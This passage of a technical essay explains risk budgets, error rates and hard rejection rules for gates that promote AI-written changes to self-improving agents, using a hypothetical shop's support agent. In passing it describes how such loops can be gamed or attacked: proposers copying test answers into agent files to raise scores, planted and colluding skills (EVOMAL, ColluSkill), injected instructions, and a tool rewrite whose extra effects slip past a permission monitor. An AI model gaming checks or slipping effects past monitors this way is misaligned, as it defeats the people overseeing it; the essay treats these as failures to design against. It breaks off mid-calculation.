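# Risk budgets and cumulative caps for AI-generated changes

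## Why many small automated changes add up to a large risk

A risk budget is a limit on the total risk an organisation accepts from a series of changes over a stated run or period. Language models now write changes to working software, including the instructions, tools and code of AI systems (sometimes their own), and automated pipelines decide which changes to keep. Checking each change separately limits the risk of that change, but not the combined effect of a few hundred changes. Over enough changes, even a very good check will let something harmful through.

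### The loop

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support agent that answers questions about orders, looks up accounts and issues refunds. The agent consists of a language model, written instructions (prompts), tools that read the order database and issue refunds, and ordinary code that connects them. A second model reads transcripts of conversations that went badly and rewrites the prompts, tools and code to try to improve the agent. It produces 200 rewrites a quarter, or about three per working day.

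The incumbent is the version of the support agent that customers talk to. The proposer is the model that rewrites the agent, and each rewrite is a candidate. A promotion gate is the procedure that decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent, and each replacement is a promotion. The shop's gate replays past conversations through both versions and compares how many each resolves. If the candidate passes, it becomes the new incumbent, and the proposer bases its next candidate on it. If it fails, the incumbent stays and the proposer writes a different candidate.

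*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey with a pool of 683 papers, describes the same loop in general form. A proposal mechanism generates possible updates from the record of an agent's actions and the feedback on them. A selection policy picks one or none, and a separate step commits the choice to the agent's lasting state.

Gates make mistakes. Say a candidate stores the results of order lookups so that replies come faster. It does well on the replayed conversations, and the gate promotes it. In live use the stored results are sometimes an hour old, so the agent fails to see that a customer already has a refund and pays a second one. This is a false promotion, meaning the promotion of a candidate that is not better than the incumbent. It is also a harmful one, because the candidate is worse. (A rewrite that changes nothing of value is a false promotion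 too, just not a harmful one.)

### From proofs to test scores

The loop originated in a design that ruled out such mistakes. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. The program must therefore ignore every improvement it cannot prove. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes and replaced them with benchmark scores. A coding agent rewrote its own code, and each new version was tested on a set of programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. Next in this line, *Statistical Gödel Machines* by Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025)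 introduced a statistical test that requires evidence that would be improbable if the candidate were no better. They acknowledge earlier related work outside this line, including work from 2015 on repeated policy updates in reinforcement learning and from 2021 on approving changes to medical prediction software.

If the axioms are right, a proved improvement cannot be a mistake, so even a thousand of them add no risk of error. Risk accumulates when changes are promoted on test scores instead, because a test score always leaves some chance of error and each promotion adds to the total.

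The Darwin Gödel Machine could tolerate a lot of error because it was a search inside a sandbox. It kept an archive of every version that ran and could still edit code, including versions that scored below their parents, since a weak version sometimes led to a strong one later. Two of its best agent's ancestors scored below their parents. Zhang and colleagues also ran a variant with no archive, which always built on its latest working version, and a poor self-modification then made later improvements harder to achieve. The shop's loop looks more like that variant because every new change starts from the one current version, which customers are using in the meantime.

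Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents they generated, but warned that where benchmarks miss properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They also did not let the agent change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Some related systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also make the procedure that generates modifications editable, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

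### The arithmetic of accumulation

Suppose the shop's gate is good, so that each promotion has only a 1% chance of being harmful, and suppose for now that these chances are independent. If the gate promotes all 200 candidates, the chance that none of them is harmful is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, about 13%. The chance of at least one harmful promotion in the quarter is therefore

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

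If each promotion has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful promotion in n promotions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The shop should expect two harmful promotions a quarter on average, and has about a one in three chance of three or more.

| Promotions | Chance of at least one harmful, at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 800 (a year) | over 99.9% | 55% |

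If the gate promotes only a quarter of the candidates, the shop is in the second row, where the risk is lower but still worrying. Even a tenfold improvement in the gate, which would be hard to achieve, leaves the shop more likely than not to adopt a harmful change within a year at full volume.

A shop can make the gate stricter to reduce the total risk, but it would struggle to confirm that the gate was strict enough. To hold the quarterly chance of at least one harmful promotion to 5% across 200 promotions, the chance per promotion has to fall to about 0.026%, or roughly one in 3,900. A shop might achieve that rate, but showing it from the track record alone, with 95% confidence, takes around 11,700 promotions without a single harmful one. At 800 promotions a year, that would take more than fourteen years.

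The 1% depends on the proposer as well as the gate, because the same gate promotes a larger share of harmful changes when more of the candidates are bad. If 100 of the 200 candidates are worse than the incumbent, and the gate passes 2% of those and 40 of the good ones, then two of the 42 promotions are harmful. That is nearly 5%, even though the gate catches 98% of bad candidates.

A simulation by Wu and colleagues shows the effect at small scale. It ran a loop that tuned a numerical-integration routine to solve as many as possible of 36 test problems within an error tolerance. Over 40 rounds, a simple gate compared each candidate setting with the incumbent on eight randomly drawn problems and promoted the candidate if it did better. At the looser of two tolerances, 76.5% of the 2,000 runs contained at least one false promotion, and all of those runs contained a harmful one. If the rounds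 were independent, an error rate of about 3.6% per round would give the same percentage. At the tighter tolerance, the same gate made no false promotions.

So the rate per change can vary greatly with the task, and someone would have to check the 1% assumed in the shop's case. The looser-tolerance runs also show that a loop's final score can hide harmful changes. The average share of problems solved rose from 47% to 76%, even though most runs had adopted something harmful along the way. A shop that looked only at its quarterly resolution rate could see it rise and miss the double refunds.

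### When the errors are correlated

The assumption of independence is convenient but probably false, because the same proposer writes all 200 candidates and will tend to repeat the same patterns. The gate also tests every candidate on the same set of replayed conversations. If that set contains no customers who paid by gift card, candidates that break gift-card refunds can pass the gate week after week.

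Correlation between errors leaves the expected number of harmful promotions at two per quarter but changes how they are distributed across quarters. Suppose that in nine quarters out of ten the test conversations cover everything important and nothing harmful gets through, while in the tenth a blind spot gives each promotion a 10% chance of being harmful. The average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one harmful promotion in a given quarter drops from 87% to about 10%. But the bad quarter has around twenty of them, all live at once and possibly making each other worse. Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance would produce. If there are exactly two every quarter, the chance of at least one is 100%. When each promotion has a 1% chance of being harmful and nothing is known about how the errors are correlated, the chance of at least one harmful promotion in a quarter could be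 anywhere from 1% to 100%.

The chance of at least one harmful promotion is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however the promotions are related. For 200 promotions at 1% each, the sum is 200%, which is not a useful limit. But if the separate chances add up to 5%, the chance of at least one harmful promotion is at most 5%. A team can therefore set a total risk allowance and use it up gradually. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this bound for false promotions in a loop where each candidate depends on everything that happened before. Their proof doesn't require the attempts to be independent, but it does require each test to keep its stated error rate given that history. The gift-card gap breaks that condition. The shop assumes a promotion adds 0.025% to the total when the real chance is far higher, so the sum it calculates no longer limits the total risk.

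### How much code AI now writes

Public figures on the volume of AI-generated changes come mostly from the developers of the AI. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*, put the AI-generated share of new code at Google at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives 25% for October 2024. Anthropic reported in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. The two companies may not be counting the same thing. Their figures also don't measure unattended loops like the shop's, since engineers at Google approve the generated code. They do show that people no longer produce most of the changes at these companies, so the main constraint is how much people can review.

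Google has since moved away from the measure. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reported that in October 2026 Pichai called the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI by then influenced every part of the code the company touched. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, he instead cited the first four weeks after engineers began using Argon, Google's newest model, when submitted code changes rose 30% and rollbacks, which reverse changes already submitted, fell by a third. Mint adds that these figures do not establish how much of the improvement is due to AI or whether it will last.

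Rollbacks are only a rough proxy for harmful promotions, because unnoticed faults don't get rolled back. Still, these two numbers are more relevant here than the share of code, because total risk is the rate per change multiplied by the number of changes. It can therefore rise even as each change gets safer. If the one-third decrease refers to the rate, then with 30% more changes the total number of rollbacks fell by only about 13%. With twice as many changes, it would have risen by a third.

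### Forbidden, better, affordable

In the tenth week of the quarter, the shop's proposer submits candidate 140, which raises the limit on refunds the support agent can pay without a staff member's approval from €50 to €200. On 400 replayed conversations, the candidate resolves 84%, compared with 81% for the incumbent.

The three points don't affect whether this candidate is forbidden. The shop may have a hard rejection rule against any automated change that widens the agent's power to pay out money. Such a rule blocks a candidate whatever its benefits and however much budget remains. If so, the gate can reject this candidate by checking it against the rule alone. Chen and colleagues make the general point that a locally successful update has evidence of usefulness but still lacks permission for broader reuse.

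If no such rule applies, the shop has to ask whether the evidence shows the candidate is better. Suppose the candidate resolved 40 conversations that the incumbent failed, and failed 28 that the incumbent resolved. A candidate with no real advantage would do at least that well on those 68 conversations about 9% of the time. That is weak support for a permanent change, and a larger test could show whether the candidate is better.

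Even if the larger test clearly favours candidate 140, the shop still has to know whether the total risk it has taken so far leaves room for one more promotion. That depends on the 139 candidates before it, so the shop needs a permanent ledger of the tests it opened, the budget it charged and the decisions it made.

The history also matters because changes that are harmless one at a time can be harmful in sequence, which the arithmetic above leaves out. Chen and colleagues distinguish a local question, whether an update changes what earlier information may do, from a longitudinal one, whether repeated selection shifts the make-up of later candidates. They trace how an observation can turn into evidence, then an instruction, then workflow policy, and finally authority over a tool. At the shop, for example, a customer mentions that staff usually waive the return fee. One candidate saves the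 remark as a note. Some weeks later, another turns the note into a line in the prompt, and a third changes the refund tool to match the prompt. Each change is small compared with the incumbent at the time, but together they let a customer's remark set the shop's refund policy.

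## Choose what the budget counts

Suppose the shop's gate promotes 100 candidates in a later quarter. Ninety-seven make the support agent slightly better, and two change nothing. One crashes the agent during a sale, and customers get no replies for six hours until staff restore the previous version. Whether the shop has stayed within its risk budget depends on what the budget counts. In practice the shop wouldn't know the true effect of every promotion, but assuming it does makes the possible measures easier to compare.

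### Counting mistakes

Let R be the number of promotions in a period and V the number of false ones. In the example quarter, R is 100 and V is 3, which includes the two changes that do nothing.

The strictest common measure is the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false promotion:

P(V ≥ 1).

A shop that caps the familywise error rate at 5% accepts a one in twenty chance of any mistake in the quarter. Medical researchers use the measure in clinical trials, which often compare several doses or outcomes at once. According to *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025), the aim is to keep false positives from endangering patients or leading to the adoption of treatments that don't work. The drawback is missed improvements. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) notes that controlling the familywise rate across many tests can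 greatly reduce power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

The familywise rate also stops being informative once mistakes are likely. *Inconistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) gives the example of 100 tests with a 5% error rate each. The probability of at least one false positive is 99%, and the expected number is five. With 1,000 such tests the probability would barely move, but the expected number would be 50. For a busy loop, it is therefore more useful to track the expected number of false promotions, or per-family error rate:

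E(V).

The expected number of mistakes is the sum of the separate chances of a mistake, so capping it at 0.05 also keeps the familywise rate at or below 5%. A cap of 2 permits two mistakes a quarter on average, and some quarters will have more. To limit how often that happens, a shop can cap the probability of at least k false positives, P(V ≥ k), which *Platform Trials* (2023) defines.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of promotions that are false:

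E[V / max(R, 1)].

The maximum in the denominator only avoids dividing by zero when the gate promotes nothing. A 5% limit permits about five false promotions in 100 and fifty in 1,000, so the allowance grows with the number of promotions. That suits fields such as genomics, where researchers run very large numbers of tests. If none of the candidates is a real improvement, the false share is 100% as soon as the gate promotes one, and the false discovery rate equals the familywise rate. A limit on the false discovery rate is more lenient only when some candidates are real improvements.

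*A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) points out that controlling the false discovery rate keeps the share of false discoveries small only on average. In the earlier example, a blind spot put about twenty harmful promotions into one quarter out of ten, but the average share is still 1%, so a shop with a 1% budget has kept to it. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, describe a stricter alternative, the false discovery exceedance, which is the probability that the share ever reaches a chosen threshold. They consider it most useful when there aren't very many tests or there is strong correlation, and the shop may have both. With a threshold of 5%, the exceedance in this example is about 10%, because one quarter in ten exceeds the threshold.

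A loop can also lower any share by adding harmless items to the denominator. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) found this effect with agents that use tools, where the items were single actions rather than promotions. They replayed recorded runs in which the agents met planted malicious instructions, and tested a gate that limited harmful events per action. The gate kept its reported rate within budget. But at three of the four settings shown, the share of runs with a harmful event was the same as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%), because the many harmless actions in a run diluted the harmful one.

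### Deciding which promotions are bad

All these formulas need a rule for what belongs in V. Wu and colleagues include every promotion whose true improvement on the chosen score is zero or negative. This rule works when a system has a single score, but many systems have several.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied software such as a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. The program has at least two performance endpoints, sensitivity (the share of blockages it finds) and specificity (the share of unaffected patients it correctly clears). The authors call an update acceptable if no endpoint falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves, so an update that changes nothing is unacceptable. They require an improvement because manufacturers have used changes without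 benefit to extend patents, make comparison harder for competitors and sell a product as improved. The patent concern doesn't apply to the shop, but a change without benefit still takes time to review and can alter what the proposer tries next.

Feng and colleagues compare each new version with every version approved before it. If it is unacceptable relative to any of them, the approval is bad. This catches what drug researchers call bio-creep, where each version is only slightly worse than the last but the latest is much worse than the first. Their first error rate, the Bad Approval Count, is

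BAC = E[number of bad approvals in the last W periods].

The window W matters as much as the cap, because a shop that allows 0.2 expected bad promotions per week allows 2.6 over a thirteen-week quarter. Feng and colleagues consider an infinite window too strict in most cases, while a single-period window can lead to poor long-run results.

They also consider the count too strict when the goal is improvement on average and occasional drops are tolerable. For that case they define a pair of measures, the Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios. A benchmark is an approved version that the tests have found superior to the previous benchmark, with no margin for losses on any endpoint. It is a bad benchmark if it isn't really superior. Over the same window,

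bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks),

bad benchmark ratio = bad benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks).

In practice they limit the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator, which is possible under weaker conditions than limiting the expected ratio.

The denominator counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could easily inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each an acceptable replacement for the other. Benchmarks require superiority, so this switching wouldn't add any. The same requirement would stop a proposer that had learned to preserve its budget by submitting trivial changes.

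Even a well-chosen ratio is a poor guide to performance unless the changes have effects of similar size. Feng and colleagues note that if every modification raises or lowers performance by exactly one unit, a bad approval ratio below one half means the current version is no worse than the original. This is no longer guaranteed when one change fixes a typo and another takes the agent offline.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, bring the size of a loss into the definition of a mistake. Their gate, TRUST, limits what they call the false evolution rate. If Δ is the candidate's true average score minus the incumbent's, and ε is the loss the team will tolerate, then

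FER = E[promotions with Δ ≤ −ε / max(all promotions, 1)].

When ε is above zero, a promotion is unacceptable if it lowers the score by ε or more, tolerated if it lowers the score by less or leaves it unchanged, and an improvement if Δ is above zero. Empty changes therefore no longer use up the budget. When ε is zero, the rate counts every promotion that fails to improve the score. Gao and colleagues also report this stricter version.

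The tolerance can leave large losses uncounted. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, ε was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a promotion that lost nine percentage points did not count as bad. Each comparison is also with the latest incumbent only, so ten promotions that lose five points each would take 50 points off the agent's score while the false evolution rate stayed at zero. They account for such losses in a separate result about the agent's final gain, which subtracts what the agent may lose within the tolerance. Feng and colleagues' rule would stop the decline earlier, because it also compares the candidate with older versions.

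### Measuring the damage

A budget can also limit the total performance lost. The simplest version adds up the drops and ignores the gains:

total loss = sum of max(−Δ, 0) over all promotions.

This permits any number of mistakes as long as they are small. Suppose the agent's resolution rate goes from 80% to 84%, 81%, 83%, 79% and finally 86% over five promotions. The drops are 3 and 4 points, so the total loss is 7 points. Gao and colleagues also report the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from any version to any later one, which here is 5 points, from 84% to 79%. Comparing only the first and last versions shows a gain of 6 points. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly distinguishes the changes accumulated along the way from the change from start to finish. On a score between 0 and 1, the change from start to finish can't exceed 1, but the accumulated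 changes can.

Gains can hide losses within a single promotion too. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested lessons that an agent drew from its own experience before the lessons were stored permanently. They measured how often a lesson failed on cases designed to expose it, and how far it lowered scores on tasks the agent could already do. The second measure averaged only the drops, so that a gain on one task couldn't cancel a loss on another. A lesson had to stay within both limits and improve the tasks it was meant for. The two measures can rank changes differently. If tasks are scored out of 100, a change that lowers ten scores by one point each does harm ten times as often as one that turns a single perfect score into zero, but its average damage across all tasks is only a tenth as large.

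Expected harm puts frequency and size into one number:

expected harm = sum of (probability of harm × severity) over all promotions.

At the shop, a reworded greeting might have a 2% chance of causing €500 of extra staff work, which is an expected harm of €10. A change to the refund tool might have a 0.1% chance of causing €200,000 of wrong payments, which is an expected harm of €200. The greeting uses twenty times as much of the budget as the refund tool if the budget counts mistakes, but only a twentieth as much if it counts expected harm.

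A shop can weigh these losses against gains. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, show that a gate improves the system on average exactly when

π × α × G > (1 − π) × β × L.

Here π is the share of proposals that are beneficial, α and β are the shares of beneficial and harmful proposals that the gate accepts, and G and L are the average gain and loss. In the earlier case, half of the 200 candidates were worse than the incumbent, and the gate accepted 2% of those and 40% of the beneficial ones. The loop produces a net gain as long as the average loss from a harmful promotion is less than twenty times the average gain from a beneficial one.

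The rarest losses matter most and are the hardest to estimate. As with the gate's overall error rate, estimating them from the track record takes a long time. Confirming that the chance of a payment error is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 promotions without one. If the true chance is 1%, the expected harm is €2,000 instead of the €200 expected at 0.1%.

### The example quarter under each measure

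Scoring the quarter with the outage requires a few more figures. The shop handles 90,000 conversations a quarter, and 900 arrived while the agent was down. The agent would normally have resolved 80% of those, so the outage prevented 720 resolutions and lowered the quarter's resolution rate by 0.8 percentage points. If such a sale happens once a quarter and the candidate has no other effect, the candidate's Δ is −0.8 points. The outage cost €30,000 in lost orders and overtime. Suppose also that 40 of the 97 improvements became benchmarks and none of the three bad promotions did.

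| Measure | Result for the quarter |
|---|---|
| Any false promotion | Yes |
| Number of false promotions | 3 |
| Share of promotions that were false | 3% |
| Bad approvals | 3 |
| Bad approval ratio | 3/41, or 7.3% |
| Bad benchmark ratio | 0% |
| False evolution, ε = 0 | 3% |
| False evolution, ε = 0.5 points | 1% |
| False evolution, ε = 10 points | 0% |
| Total performance lost | 0.8 points |
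| Loss from first version to last | None |
| Cost of harm | €30,000 |

These results come from a single quarter, but most of the budgets limit a probability or an average over many possible quarters. For example, one false promotion in a quarter doesn't show that the familywise rate was above 5%.

Most of the counts give the outage and an empty change the same weight. Without the outage, the share of false promotions would have been 2% instead of 3%, and the shop would have saved the entire €30,000. The false evolution rate distinguishes the outage from an empty change only if the tolerance ε is between zero and 0.8 points. At the ten-point tolerance from Gao and colleagues' experiments, the rate doesn't count the outage.

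The problem would be worse if the candidate had also raised the resolution rate by one point whenever the agent was running. Its average effect would then have been slightly positive, so it would count as an improvement on this score, and no error rate based on the score would include it. The shop would need a separate endpoint for downtime, or a record of the cost, to see that anything had gone wrong.

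### How much damage a lower error rate prevents

Wu and colleagues ran simulations that show how far error rates and damage can diverge. Each run had 40 rounds, and candidates could have a strong gain, a weak gain, no effect or a negative effect. One gate tested each candidate at a 5% error rate, with no limit across the run. The other shared a 5% error budget among all the tests in the run. Wu and colleagues ran each gate 2,000 times in each of four settings.

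The shared budget reduced the share of runs with a false promotion from 3.35–3.95% under separate tests to 0.15–0.20%. Wu and colleagues then separated runs with at least one harmful promotion from those with only zero-effect mistakes, and found that the zero-effect runs accounted for 98.7–100% of the reduction. In one setting, separate tests produced 79 runs with a false promotion, only one of which included a harmful promotion. The budget cut the 79 to 3, and the one with a harmful promotion was among the 76 it removed.

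A reasonable test should produce this pattern. Among bad candidates, those with no effect are the hardest to tell from good ones, so they pass most often. Clearly worse candidates rarely pass even a 5% test, so a stricter limit would prevent little additional harm.

The stricter limit also blocked beneficial changes. In the setting with 79 faulty runs, where strong candidates gained 0.25, beneficial promotions per run fell from 5.36 to 5.03. Where strong candidates gained only 0.10, beneficial promotions fell from 1.30 to 0.32 per run, and the final score fell by about three quarters. Some of this loss came from the test Wu and colleagues used, which was poor at detecting small gains. Still, a team with similar candidates would give up many real improvements mainly to avoid changes that do nothing.

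Other loops can have a different mix of mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' numerical-integration experiment, every faulty run included a harmful promotion, and either form of confirmation testing eliminated the observed mistakes. A team therefore has to record zero-effect and harmful promotions separately to know how much a lower error rate helps. Even a low rate of harmful promotions doesn't limit the size of each loss. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not bound rare, catastrophic losses.

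### Matching the measure to the change

For changes that staff can undo quickly and completely, such as a reworded greeting, a limit on the share of bad promotions is usually enough. Each mistake does little harm and is soon fixed, while a limit on the chance of any mistake would block many useful changes. Cheng and colleagues saw this trade-off in an agent that repairs code, where more permissive gates let some immediate losses through but could achieve higher average performance. The shop should count benchmarks in the denominator, so that trivial promotions don't enlarge the allowance, and keep any tolerance small. It should also track total performance lost, because staff can only undo a fault they have noticed. Wu and colleagues note that even after staff restore an old version, the resources already used and the improvements the loop might have found on another path may be gone.

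Changes that could cause costly faults need a budget for expected harm, preferably measured in money. A fault in the order lookup might cost €100 or €100,000, but a count of faults would record either as one. Since the shop can only guess at the probability of the largest losses, it should set a separate limit on the chance of any loss it couldn't comfortably absorb. Otherwise, one optimistic estimate could make a dangerous change seem to fit the budget.

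Some changes can cause irreversible harm, such as deleting customers' order histories or sending their personal data outside the company. For these changes, the budget should limit the probability of even one such event over the whole period. It should count the event itself rather than an average across promotions, because a candidate can leak data and still raise the average resolution rate, and no later improvement brings the data back. Yu and colleagues do this in their record of harmful events, which has a category for irreversible actions and keeps an event even if the agent later recovers. The shop should likewise give no credit for a rollback after a leak. A 1% cap still allows a 1% chance of permanent loss each period. Where that is too much, the shop needs a rule that blocks the change outright.

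## Set the rules that reject a candidate outright

If even a 1% chance of permanent harm is too much, as it may be with a leak of customers' addresses, the shop needs rules that reject a candidate outright. It has to decide which conditions deserve such a rule and find out how reliably it can check them.

### Conditions that belong in a hard rule

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a promotion rule that covers most of the usual conditions. A candidate must improve by a set amount on held-out tasks, reach a minimum safety score and add no more than a set amount of risk. It may gain only approved permissions, and it must have a complete record of where it came from (its provenance) and an available rollback. It can't change the thresholds or the tests. The system refuses the change if the audit record is incomplete or the evaluator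 is uncertain. The paper presents a design without an implementation, so the rule is useful as a checklist, but the paper gives no evidence that it works.

Hard rules suit yes-or-no conditions, such as permissions, provenance, rollback, limits on data access, forbidden interfaces, and safety invariants (properties that must hold in every version). For most of these rules, a program can check one part exactly, but another part still needs judgement.

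| Rule at the shop | What a program can check exactly | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions: no new power to pay out money | Whether the candidate requests a permission missing from the approved list | Whether an approved tool does more than its description states |
| Data access: no reading of payment details | Which database fields the agent's account can read | Whether a reply reveals something personal |
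| Forbidden interfaces: no contact with outside services | Which network addresses the agent can reach | Whether an allowed service forwards data elsewhere |
| Safety invariant: no refund above the amount paid | The refund against the payment record | Whether the customer was entitled to it |
| Provenance: every change has a recorded source | Whether the record exists and has a valid signature | Whether the source justifies the change |
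| Rollback: staff can restore the previous version | Whether a trial restoration works | Whether staff can reverse what the agent did in the meantime |

Provenance and rollback matter most after a mistake. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an attack called EVOMAL, in which an agent imitates a planted skill, saves its own version under a new name and retrieves that version for later tasks. Deleting the planted skill would leave the copy in place, so the provenance record has to link each stored item to everything derived from it, and a rollback has to cover all of those items. The survey also describes ColluSkill, a set of installed skills that are each incomplete but together carry out a harmful workflow. The shop should therefore apply its rules to the whole system as it would be after the promotion, as well as to the changed lines.

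Ordinary performance losses mostly don't belong in a hard rule. Candidate 140 failed 28 conversations that the incumbent had resolved, so a rule against making any conversation worse would have blocked it. If the agent's replies vary from run to run, such a rule could even block an exact copy of the incumbent.

### Why a gain must not offset a breach

For ordinary losses, a gate can reasonably weigh gains against harm. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, do this in a loop that edits an agent's prompts, skills and memory. A reviewer scores the candidate and the incumbent from 0 to 100 on the same tasks, using a checklist written for each task in advance. The hurt is the sum of the drops on tasks that got worse, divided by the total number of tasks. The gate's rule, called Soft-HURT, promotes the candidate when

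candidate's mean score − incumbent's mean score > hurt.

The left side has already subtracted the drops. If every drop counts towards the hurt, the gains must therefore add up to more than twice the losses. (GUARD can be set to ignore drops small enough to be noise.)

The rule seems to serve its purpose well. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, average accuracy across five office domains fell from 66.5% to 56.1%. All 19 of the promotions that GUARD made after running the candidates scored at least as well on held-out tasks as the unedited agent. A promotion could still be worse than the version just before it, because the comparison was with the unedited agent. The formal guarantee covers only the reviewer's scores on the tasks used in the gate.

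Soft-HURT would be a poor way to protect customers' addresses. Suppose the shop scores a candidate on 100 replayed conversations. It gains 10 points on 30 of them and loses 100 points on one, where the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger. The mean score rises by 2 points and the hurt is 1 point, so the gate promotes the candidate. Setting GUARD's optional cap on the number of tasks that may get worse to zero would block this candidate, but it would also block a candidate whose only fault was a clumsier greeting.

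Any such exchange rate lets a large enough gain offset a breach. A proposer that writes hundreds of candidates will sometimes produce one that breaks the rule and gains enough to be accepted, especially if breaking the rule itself raises the score. The trade is also unfair to the customer whose address leaks, since the benefit goes to the shop and to other customers.

The survey by Chen and colleagues models a self-evolving agent in which an estimate of usefulness ranks the candidates, while a separate authorisation condition restricts which ones are eligible and what they may do. Under this model, the shop would first discard every candidate that breaks a rule, then look for the best of the rest.

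The survey also lists what to check when an update turns evidence from one episode into something more permanent or general. The authorisation must cover the new role, and the safety conditions attached to the evidence must still hold in the new setting. The system must have kept any counterevidence, and staff must be able to trace the update to its source. Turning the customer's remark about return fees into refund policy would fail the first check, because nobody authorised the loop to do that. Passing such checks shows only that a candidate complies with the written rules, which the survey warns may omit something users need.

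### The gates in OpenETA and HarnessEvolve

OpenETA, which Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, released as open-source software, lets a language model control a robot through a fixed set of tools. The model can propose lessons from its own experience, but only the surrounding software can promote them. A candidate passes through these steps:

1. The model writes the candidate without seeing the evaluation results.
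2. The software rejects it if it has the wrong format or breaks a fixed contract.
3. A reviewer working in a separate context accepts or rejects it.
4. The software replays the original task from the same starting conditions, and rejects the candidate if it can't reproduce the success it was based on.
5. The software compares runs with and without the candidate on held-out tasks. It rejects the candidate if there is no gain, or if there is any safety or contract regression.
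6. The software promotes the candidate and records its source, its version and how to roll it back.

The fixed contracts forbid a candidate from redefining a tool or bypassing a safety check. They also forbid storing coordinates or reusing old robot positions, which might be wrong as soon as someone moves an object. A candidate must pass the contract check, the review, the replay and the held-out test. A large gain on the held-out test can't make up for failing any of the others.

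*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, allows a rejected candidate to be revised. It is designed to improve an agent's prompts, skills, tools and code after failed tasks. One danger is that the proposer copies the failed questions and their answers into the agent's files, which raises the training score without making the agent more capable. A gate agent therefore inspects every edited file and scores it from 0 to 1 for this leakage. It rejects the update if the score is above 0.8 or the file has more than five new worked examples. The proposer receives the reason and may revise the update up to three times before the loop abandons it.

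An update that passes is then tested on batches of 40 tasks. It must do at least as well as the incumbent on the current batch and may lose no more than 2.5 percentage points, or one task, on either of the two previous batches. This regression limit can block a candidate outright, but it permits small losses that can add up over many promotions, as they can under TRUST's tolerance.

The gate agent rejects any update that fails the leakage check, however much it improves accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues removed that check and the limit on examples, final accuracy on questions about telecom networks fell from 86.9% to 80.1%. They tested only one model on one benchmark, but the result suggests that rejecting apparent improvements can make an agent more accurate in the end. With the check in place, the proposer can't raise the score by memorising, so the updates that pass are more likely to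 help on new tasks.

### Exact checks and fallible checks

A check is exact if it always gives the right answer when its assumptions hold. Comparing a candidate's permissions with an approved list is exact, and so is a type check, which confirms that a program never passes one kind of data where it needs another. A valid proof that no refund can exceed the payment is also exact.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, prove what an exact permission check can achieve for an agent that keeps changing. When a user authorises the agent, the system fixes a ceiling, which is the complete set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. At any time, some part of the ceiling is active. A monitor outside the agent compares each requested action with the active part. The proof is a chain in which each set lies inside the next:

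actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling.

The agent's effects therefore stay within what the user granted, however often it rewrites itself. As with the Gödel machine's proofs, the risk doesn't grow with the number of changes.

This result depends on a few assumptions. Every protected action must go through the monitor, and the agent must be unable to alter it. Any authority the agent passes on to another agent must stay within a ceiling. A request must include everything the action will do. Suppose a candidate has rewritten the shop's refund tool so that it also emails the receipt to any address in the order notes, but the tool requests permission only to pay €40. The monitor approves the payment and doesn't check the email. When an assumption is false, an exact check can miss every candidate that exploits the gap, so the shop has to test the assumptions.

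Other rules depend on a detector that can make mistakes, such as a classifier that looks for personal data in replies, a second language model acting as judge, or a red team (people or models who try to provoke a violation). Even if the rule allows no exceptions, the detector will miss some violations.

An early version of GUARD's reviewer relied on a language model alone and gave passing scores to 12 of 54 runs in which the agent's actions had failed to execute properly. Zhang and colleagues then added deterministic checks in a sandbox, and the new reviewer passed none of 23 such runs. They call the second figure a sanity check, because the scoring formula gives zero to any run with a blocking error. Even so, the comparison makes a good case for moving as much of a rule as possible into exact checks, since a program can detect a failed command without a model's judgment.

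### How many violations get through

Suppose 5% of the shop's candidates would reveal personal data in their replies, and a detector catches 99% of those. The chance that a given candidate breaks the rule and gets past the detector is

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

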